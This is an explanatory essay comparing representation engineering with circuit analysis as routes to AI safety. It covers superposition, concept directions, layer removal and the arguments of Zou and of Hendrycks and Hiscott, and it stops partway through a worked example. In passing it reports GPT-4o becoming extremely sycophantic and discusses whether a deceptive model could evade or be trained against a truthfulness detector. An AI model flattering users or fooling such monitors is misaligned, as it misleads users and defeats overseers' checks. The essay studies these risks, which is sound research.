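# Representation Engineering and Circuit Analysis: Which Has Done More for AI Safety?

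## Neurons, circuits, features and directions

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, without indicating what each one does. Interpretability interests AI safety researchers because behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Examining a model's internals might reveal that it is deceiving its user, or that it reaches an acceptable answer for a bad reason.

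Circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability, breaks a network into small parts and traces how they combine to produce an answer. Representation engineering, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) set out as a distinct area, looks for the pattern of activity that represents a whole concept, such as honesty. It then reads or changes that pattern without first explaining how the network produces it. Between 2023 and 2025, proponents of representation engineering argued that it had produced more results of practical use for safety than circuit analysis and deserved more of the field's effort. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary, and the two approaches share more of it than the dispute suggests.

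### The residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at one layer and one token position are its activations there. Researchers treat each such list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and most claims in both traditions are about vectors in that space.

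At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers communicate. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in:

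stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Apart from some rescaling, the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added to it. Information stays in the vector unless a later layer deletes it by adding its negative. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can remove one term or add another and see how the output changes. Circuit analysts often remove terms to find out which components matter, while representation engineers often add them to change how the model behaves.

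The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

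### Neurons with several meanings

Early interpretability work looked for meaning in single neurons, following the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual cell as the functional unit of the nervous system. This sometimes works. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of product reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. More often, a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they prevent us from understanding a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. Labelling the individual axes of the residual stream has a more basic problem. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read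 from it and write to it would give a model with identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect those axes to be more meaningful than other directions.

The leading explanation for why training produces this muddle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can occur, using a network small enough to understand completely. The network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. It compressed the feature vector x into h = Wx and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a learned weight matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

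The network represented more of the five features when they were present less often. When all of them were usually active, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

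Features in the pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives about 0.31 and a reading along either of the two far arrows gives about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a suitable offset removes the 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads about 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads about 0.62. The code therefore works only if features are rarely active together. Most properties of text meet this condition; few sentences, for example, concern both bridges and tax law. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane. A space of n dimensions holds only n arrows at exact right angles to each other, but the number of arrows it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

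Superposition in large language models is less certain than the popularity of the idea implies. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis for such models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own. Superposition is therefore one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers have observed.

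### Concepts as directions

If the neuron is the wrong unit, the next candidate is the direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. One activation can extend along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which extends far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

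The idea that networks represent features as directions is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" among a network's word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, give an engineering reason to expect such directions. A layer begins with a linear operation, so one of its neurons can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to decode.

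*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the hypothesis holds. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false. Some transformers represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition as points along a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, including for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning. But it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and success with one concept in one model is poor evidence about another concept or model. The mathematical arguments for linearity that the survey examines apply only to a network's last layer, while in experiments on sentiment and toxicity, reading and steering worked best in the middle layers. Anyone who wants to use a deception direction as a safeguard therefore has to show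 that it works in the model and layer where they plan to use it.

In a case from the same survey, the choice of concept greatly affected the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied whether the activations of a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello encoded the state of the board. They recovered the board with 62 to 75% accuracy when they looked for a linear encoding of "black" and "white" pieces, and with 99% accuracy when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead. A researcher who starts with a human concept may choose the wrong one and conclude that the network lacks information that it actually encodes in different terms.

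### One example, four tools

Sentiment is again a useful example because researchers have studied it with tools from both traditions. They can record a model's activations for two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The film was wonderful, and I told my friends" and "The film was dreadful, and I told my friends", at the same layer and position, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Averaging the differences over many such contrastive pairs gives a concept direction for sentiment. There are several ways to compute this direction, with different strengths.

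A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. The simplest kind measures how far an activation reaches along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. A sentiment probe, for example, classifies text as favourable above the threshold and unfavourable below it. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that deleting the sentiment direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. In a two-way test, where guessing scores 50%, an equivalent loss would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 60%.

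A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. If h is the current activation and v is the sentiment direction, the model continues from h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength of the effect and its sign sets whether the text becomes more positive or more negative. Alex Turner and colleagues used this method in 2023 to shift the output of several models from negative to positive sentiment. The method requires no retraining, and the user can switch the effect off.

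Neither tool explains how the sentiment got there. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the sentiment study, the researchers found that a model gathers sentiment at neutral places such as commas and names, as well as keeping it at words like "dreadful". Deleting the direction at commas alone accounted for nearly half of the lost accuracy. A circuit for the example sentence would therefore include attention heads that copy sentiment from the adjective to the comma, and others that retrieve it from the comma when the model has to give its verdict. The researchers traced the main roles to a small subset of heads and neurons.

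A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to express each activation of the model under study as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. The training uses no labels, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Afterwards, a researcher reads the passages that activate a given feature most strongly and judges what it seems to represent, such as praise. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers at the company amplified this feature, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Not every feature is as well supported, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no causal role in the model or may be illusory.

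### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues compared the two traditions to two views in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains thought by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of populations of neurons and puts less emphasis on how they are connected.

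Suppose a monkey has to judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. A Sherringtonian follows the signal from motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex to cells that add up the evidence until it crosses a threshold. A Hopfieldian plots the joint activity of many cells as one point in a space, with one axis for the motion and one for the choice, and explains the decision by the path the point takes.

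Mechanistic interpretability, on this analogy, is Sherringtonian, and representation engineering is Hopfieldian. Zou and colleagues sharpened the contrast with a table of associations, here in paraphrase:

| Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|
| Composition | Decomposition |
| Small chunks | Big chunks |
| Works with neurons and the circuits they form | Works with whole representations |
| Resembles the biology of the brain | Resembles the psychology of the mind |
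| Explanation by mechanism | Explanation by function |
| Find small mechanisms and combine them to solve a larger problem | Break a large problem into smaller ones by finding subsystems |
| Microscopic | Macroscopic |

*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* says that representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry. It adds that the two can overlap, and that research should proceed both from the top down and from the bottom up.

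The analogy conveys the difference in temperament well, but it is limited as an argument. The population view appeals to neuroscientists partly because of their instruments. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links the view's rise to techniques that record many neurons at once, and notes that it lets researchers study the geometry of representations even though they measure neural activity only indirectly. Interpretability researchers can read every activation exactly, so this reason does not apply to them. They do share the other reason, that complex behaviour may be easier to understand at a higher level. Neuroscientists had not settled the matter either. A session at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), brought advocates of the two views together to look for common ground.

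### Where the contrast blurs

The bigger problem is on the machine learning side. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue there yet. But a year earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper in the circuits tradition, had already described features as directions spread over many neurons. SAEs then provided a method for finding those directions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares Anthropic's early work of this kind with the move in neuroscience from studying single cells to studying populations.

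An SAE feature thus fits neither column of the table. It seems top-down because it is a pattern across a population of neurons, but it also seems bottom-up because researchers find it without choosing a concept in advance and circuit analysts use such features as nodes in their circuits. Surveys therefore draw the boundary between the two fields differently. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) counts unsupervised feature learning, including SAEs, among the methods of representation engineering. Barez and colleagues cover representation engineering and steering within a survey of mechanistic interpretability. The same experiment can count as a success for either side, depending on which survey one follows.

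In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) draw a clearer distinction between work that "identifies the roles of network components" and work that "identifies network components for given roles". The distinction depends on where the researcher starts, not on the size of what they find. It also clears up a confusion over "decomposition", which can mean decomposing a problem or decomposing a network. The 2023 table lists decomposition as top-down, but Sharkey and colleagues treat it as the first step of reverse engineering, the prime example of bottom-up work.

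From here on, "top-down" means work that starts from a chosen concept and looks for its representation in the network. "Bottom-up" means work that starts from the network's parts, or from a decomposition made without labels, and interprets them afterward. Probes for deception and steering vectors made from contrastive pairs are therefore top-down. Training an SAE is bottom-up, even though its features are directions. Some projects combine the two. The sentiment study started with a chosen concept and went on to examine attention heads, and an auditor who searches an SAE's dictionary for a feature that matches "deception" starts from a concept but uses features found bottom-up.

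## The argument for working top-down, premise by premise

The case for prioritizing top-down work took shape between October 2023 and May 2025. Zou and colleagues gave the theoretical reasons in the 2023 paper that named representation engineering (RepE). A year later, in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) complained that interpretability research on small models and narrow settings had little effect on how anyone monitors or controls the systems people use. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) built on that complaint to give advice about allocating resources. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was also the last author of the 2023 paper.

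Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Complexity: scientists understand complex systems best through regularities at a higher level than the parts.
2. Compression: nobody can reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation that a person can grasp without losing the edge cases.
3. Layer removal: networks largely keep their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so individual parts explain little.
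4. The bottom-up record: years of bottom-up research have returned almost nothing.
5. The top-down record: RepE has already helped developers make models forget dangerous knowledge, behave more honestly, resist attacks and express different values.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that bottom-up interpretability should get fewer resources. Their points about complexity, compression and layer removal are reasons to expect bottom-up work to fail, while the two track records are evidence that it has failed and that another approach has succeeded. The conclusion also depends on an assumption they state only in passing, that a field's past returns predict its future returns well.

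### Complexity and the ideal gas

Zou and colleagues drew the complexity premise from the physicists P. W. Anderson and Murray Gell-Mann, who held that a complex system has regularities that a list of its parts will not reveal. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing each molecule, and that few psychologists explain a decision by working out what every neuron contributed. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* lists a more specific example among its lessons from neuroscience, which is that one small circuit can carry out different functions depending on the chemical signals around it. A wiring diagram alone would therefore not show what such a circuit is doing.

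In his talk, Zou used the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n its amount, T its temperature and R a constant. The molecules in a container collide chaotically, but the other quantities are enough to predict the pressure. Zou said that nobody needs to examine the underlying mechanism.

The same example shows what the lower level is good for. The law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected it for the attraction between molecules (a) and the space they take up (b):

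(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar, differing by less than half a per cent. In a 0.2-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal gas law predicts about 125 bar and the van der Waals equation about 68. Because molecular theory explains why the ideal gas law works, it also indicates where the law will break down, which the law itself does not.

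A concept direction, like a simple law, may hold only in conditions similar to those where it was tested. Zou reported that researchers could find a direction from perhaps 128 examples in a narrow format and use it to control a model, and that the effect carried over to new styles of prompt and to settings where the model acts more independently. This is good evidence about the settings they tried, but weaker evidence about a more capable model or one that has learned to conceal what it is doing.

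Defenders of top-down work can reply that testing can find the limits of a regularity without a theory of the parts. Experimenters measured departures from the gas law in the 1840s, a generation before van der Waals explained them. But they could compress a gas whenever they liked, while safety researchers cannot easily produce a model that is really deceiving them, which is the case a deception detector has to handle. Zou also remarked that the gas law is "protected by statistical mechanics". In other words, physicists are justified in ignoring the parts because they have a theory of them, and nobody has a comparable theory for transformers.

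Zou and colleagues also wrote that changing a low-level mechanism often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of the system, which is why safety engineers commonly work from the top down. But a steering vector changes the network at one place too. Every later layer receives h + αv instead of h, and how those layers respond may be no easier to predict than the effect of disabling an attention head.

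The philosophers of science Kästner and Crook start from a similar premise but reach a different conclusion. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they agree that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole, but they think mechanistic interpretability is the way to get that understanding. The position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends using each level of analysis to constrain the others, so that an account of what a system does has to fit what its components can do. Zou and colleagues came close to this view in 2023 when they called for "staircases between the bottom and top level". Complexity is a good reason to start with concepts such as honesty, but not to ignore the lower level.

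### Compression and edge cases

The compression premise compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation a person can use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such an explanation existed, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They add that a summary loses the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise. They also compare models with people, who know more than they can tell. A driver, for example, often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next.

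This arithmetic applies to explaining the whole model. Zou and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability in 2023 as an attempt to reverse engineer networks fully, and some researchers have had that ambition. Sharkey and colleagues, however, define the field's purpose by concrete scientific and engineering goals, many of which require much less than a full explanation. An investigator who wants to know how a model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer does not need to explain how it stores facts about chemistry. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced the last steps of that choice in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to 45 attention heads and MLPs.

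The driver is also a poor comparison, because people cannot inspect their own neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can read every variable in a neural network and rerun it with any of them changed, although most of those variables have no obvious meaning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2025) argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and he notes that biologists have not given up on understanding living things.

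A partial explanation can also be useful if its users know how incomplete it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the fit between an explanation and a model is well defined, so researchers can assess an incomplete explanation instead of choosing between a complete one and none.

Even so, explaining one behaviour at a time leaves two problems. First, an explanation may cover less of the behaviour than it seems to. Lieberum and colleagues found that theirs only partly held when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters. Second, nobody can list in advance every behaviour that needs explaining, so the list may omit a dangerous one. The compression premise is therefore a serious objection to certifying, from a readable explanation, that a model contains nothing harmful, but a much weaker objection to investigating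 a particular failure.

The objection about compression also applies to top-down tools. LLaMA-2-13B, one of the models Zou and colleagues studied, has 13 billion weights. A direction in its activation space consists of 5,120 numbers, about 2.5 million times fewer, and a detector built on that direction reduces each activation to a single score. If compression loses edge cases, an honesty direction loses them too. Somebody still has to measure how often the detector is wrong in unusual cases, even if it is meant as an instrument rather than an explanation, like a thermometer that is useful to people who know no physics. Hendrycks and Hiscott hold explanations to the same standard.

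### What survives when a layer is removed

Hendrycks and Hiscott call layer removal a strong argument for working top-down. The evidence first came from image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer network that kept a running sum, as transformers do in the residual stream, then deleted its blocks one at a time. Most of these deletions made no noticeable difference to accuracy. In VGG, an older design without the running sum, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

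Their explanation was that a residual network contains many routes from input to output. Each block computes

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

so information can go through the block or around it. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one block closes half of them, whereas VGG has only one route to lose. Their network had 54 blocks. After they deleted ten, 2⁴⁴ routes remained and the network still classified about 80% of images correctly. Klaus Greff and colleagues offered another account in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016). They proposed that successive blocks refine one estimate, in which case skipping a block leaves the estimate rougher without destroying it.

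Transformers turned out to be similar. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Zou and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that results of this kind were "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

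But averages over ordinary text hide large losses on particular tasks. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Summarisation was mostly unaffected, but removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on school maths problems and coding tasks. To test whether the models had only lost the ability to write out a long solution, the researchers asked for just the first token of each answer to 200 simple sums. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still reduced accuracy substantially. Removing layer 23 of a Qwen model made unbalanced parentheses much more common in its code.

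The researchers also removed a quarter of the layers at once and then retrained the models. Llama recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) describes the same split between choosing and writing. The split is not universal. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) audited 20 studies and upheld one layer-removal result in which arithmetic failed while knowledge survived. In another, a Llama 2 model's corrected scores on multiple-choice tasks ranged from a 14% gain to a 62% loss. Still, some layers clearly matter far more for arithmetic or for closing brackets than for other things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that parts explain little.

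A model that survives a deletion may have a backup for the deleted part. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from an unrelated prompt. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of what the leading answer's score had lost. A model's survival after a deletion is therefore no evidence that its components explain little about its behaviour.

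Zou and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence against a purely circuit-based account. McGrath and colleagues instead took it as a warning against assuming that a component is unimportant because deleting it has little effect. They suggested that a model is more likely to withstand the deletion of its more important components.

Self-repair is irregular, and it doesn't always come from backup components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for individual attention heads on text like that used in training. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but deleting the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The paper found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's own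 contribution. Perhaps 30% of it involved no backup component. Deleting a head tends to shrink the vector in the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the output then amplifies what is left.

Circuit analysts rely on deletion to find out which components matter, but this is difficult when another component takes over from the deleted one. They then have to decide whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that normally produces it or its backup. A developer who disabled a harmful circuit without knowing about its backup might also find that the harmful behaviour continued.

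Top-down methods have a related problem. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. The researchers think this helps explain why steering works only when people amplify a feature to extreme values, since the next layer may remove part of what they add.

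The argument from layer removal also misdescribes circuit analysis. Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast isolated components with the organisation between them, and say the organisation is more informative. But circuit analysts study organisation, because a circuit consists of components and their connections. Neuroscientists use "mechanistic" in the same way, and the definition in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* covers the arrangement of the parts and the causal relations among them. Lad and colleagues used their layer-deletion experiments to propose four stages of processing, from combining neighbouring tokens in the early layers to sharpening the prediction in the last. Layer removal is therefore a poor argument against circuit analysis, though it is a good one against explaining a network by labelling its neurons one at a time.

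### Sorting the five exhibits

Hendrycks and Hiscott illustrate the bottom-up record with five lines of research that generated excitement and then disappointed. They describe the overall returns as "roughly nonexistent". Only one of the five is circuit analysis in the full sense.

| Exhibit | What researchers did | What went wrong, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott | Is it circuit analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
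| Feature visualization | Found or generated images that strongly activate a neuron | Neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret | No. It is bottom-up, but it examines neurons without their connections |
| Saliency maps | Highlighted the parts of an input that seemed to matter most to a decision | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers | No. It concerns the input, not the network's parts |
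| BERT illusion | Collected the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT | The pattern vanished on a different dataset | No. It examines a single neuron |
| Chinchilla | Traced the components that select an answer letter | It took months, and the explanation was partial | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Decomposed activations into features without using labels | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | In part. Circuits can be built from SAE features, but this test involved no circuit |

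The grouping widened over time. In 2023 Zou and colleagues listed saliency maps, feature visualization and mechanistic interpretability as three separate approaches. In his 2024 talk Zou grouped saliency maps and mechanistic interpretability under one "mechanistic view", and Hendrycks and Hiscott also used a broad category. The broad category is how they count a decade or more of failure, although the work on transformer circuits by Elhage and colleagues dates only from 2021. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability more narrowly, as the production of causal and falsifiable explanations of a model, which would hardly include a map of important pixels.

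SAEs are the hardest evidence to assign to either side, because their features are directions. Using a direction to flag harmful intent is probing, so the test compared SAEs, as a source of detectors, with a simpler method. The result fairly counts against SAEs, but it is weak evidence about whether tracing circuits is worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also relied on a decision by Google DeepMind, which they described differently in two editions. In the newsletter, they wrote that the company was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. On the AI Frontiers website, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they made the narrower claim that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising SAEs, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability.

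The complaint still has some force after the examples are sorted. In the work on feature visualization, BERT and Chinchilla, researchers built a tidy account from selected examples, and the account weakened on a wider range of data. This is evidence about how interpretability researchers, including circuit analysts, have worked. Potts, who defends the field, concedes that he cannot yet point to a success story in safety, though he can point to gains elsewhere. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, a circuit that continues repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. But his concession covers interpretability as a whole, including RepE, so it weakens the top-down record as well.

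Potts also rejects the assumption that past results predict future ones. Many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. The example shows that an approach with a poor record can later succeed, but it does not help anyone tell a neglected breakthrough from a real dead end.

### From both approaches to one

In 2023, Zou and colleagues wanted research in both directions. Hendrycks and Hiscott later recommended reducing the resources for mechanistic interpretability, though not abandoning it, and planning on the assumption that it will not work out. They were not speaking for everyone who works on RepE. Andy Zou did not co-write their essay, and he had said in his talk that combinations of the two approaches could be interesting.

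The 2023 paper already included the premises about complexity and layer removal, but it called for both kinds of research, so those premises cannot have been enough to justify cuts then. Later experiments have not strengthened them. The 2025 essay added the compression premise and, more importantly, a verdict on the two approaches' records. It also responded to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called the month before for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Zou and colleagues had already compared RepE itself to an MRI scan, and Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that a scan shows which areas of a brain are active without tracing thoughts from neuron to neuron.

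Several readers questioned the choice between the two. The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* asked why both could not be valuable, and cited the Golden Gate Bridge feature and an Anthropic experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by suppressing features for Texas and amplifying features for China. Another participant thought the experiment was less clean than it looked, because the researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2, when multiplying by 0 should have been enough if the features had captured the concept properly. This participant still wanted research on SAEs, but wanted it to examine their known faults and compare them with strong baselines.

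In a reply below the essay, one reader objected that RepE treats concepts as fixed, straight directions, an assumption that may fail in ambiguous situations, where interpretability matters most. Another, who signed as John, described an SAE study of a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of the 15 features tested, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time. But three of five groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. John found these groups with a bottom-up tool, yet they resemble the population-level patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying. Because this is a brief report in a comment, it is better evidence that the top-down and bottom-up categories overlap than that the method works.

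### Four tests of a usable safety result

The essay compares the two records unevenly. Hendrycks and Hiscott examine five disappointments on the bottom-up side in some detail, but they cover the top-down side in one sentence that lists their own camp's successes without mentioning baselines, failures or later attacks. A fair comparison has to ask the same questions of both, and people in the debate have already proposed four suitable ones.

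| Test | What it requires | Who proposed or applied it |
|---|---|---|
| It beats a baseline | The method does better than the simplest rival on the same task | Hendrycks and Hiscott, against SAEs; a participant in *SAE vs. RepE*, as advice to SAE researchers |
| It works on a frontier model | The result comes from a model close to the most capable of its time | Lieberum and colleagues, for circuit analysis; Zou, in asking for impact on current systems |
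| It holds on new data | The result survives inputs unlike those used to develop it | Lieberum and colleagues, for circuit analysis; Hendrycks and Hiscott, against the BERT and Chinchilla results |
| Someone relied on it | A developer, evaluator or other party used it to make a decision or to run a system | Potts, for interpretability as a whole; Zou, in a looser form |

The baseline test is the most contested. A contributor to the forum discussion *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to compete with methods that skip it. The research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. This is a reasonable worry about how to fund science. But the disputed claim is about usable safety results, and a developer who can get the same protection from a well-written prompt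 has no practical reason to use a more elaborate method.

Lieberum and colleagues chose a large model because earlier circuit studies had used very small ones, including two-layer transformers and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Zou arrived at a similar standard from security research, where Nicholas Carlini and others have said that attacks on systems nobody uses do not matter much. Meeting this standard once is not enough, because a model at the frontier in 2023 is far from it in 2026.

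The new data a safety method faces includes deliberate attempts to defeat it. After the talk, a listener asked Zou whether a measurement of truthfulness would be robust enough to train against, or whether a self-aware model could fool it. He answered that a measurement stops being good when it becomes the target, then pointed to how well RepE carries over to unfamiliar settings. But a detector can work on many new kinds of prompt and still fail once developers train a model to score well on it.

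For reliance, Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit, a weight or an activation to detect or correct it. Zou's candidate for a "real world test" was a public contest, run by his company Gray Swan AI, in which anyone could try to make protected models produce harmful output. Such a contest is a demanding test on new data, but it does not by itself show that anyone depends on the protection.

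## How concept directions are found, and what the first results showed

Researchers had found concept directions in language models before 2023, but Zou and colleagues generalized the procedure for finding them and tried it on many concepts, from honesty to risk. They called it Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. It typically needs 5 to 128 examples or pairs of examples.

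### From a prompt to a direction

For truthfulness, the recipe goes as follows:

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question and an answer, then ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Run the model on each text and record its activation at the last token, where the model is about to give its judgement.
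3. Group the texts into pairs, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and scale the differences to the same length.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This direction is the reading vector, v.
5. To read a new text, record its activation h in the same way and compute the dot product h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … A higher score means more of the concept.

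When Zou and colleagues left out the template and gave the model only the scenario's text, their readings of how pleasant the scenario was became much less accurate.

For behaviours such as lying, the researchers used pairs of instructions instead. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Both continue with the same statement. The researchers recorded activations at every token of the response because the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.

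PCA begins by subtracting the average of all the points. If every difference were "honest minus dishonest", this step would remove the direction the researchers want, so they reverse the sign of every other difference. For concepts such as truthfulness, they can pair texts at random, without labels, so the order of the true and false texts already varies.

The difference of means is simpler but needs labels. Researchers average the activations of the texts that have the concept, average those of the texts that lack it, and subtract:

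v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose that activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and that four pairs of prompts gave these results:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
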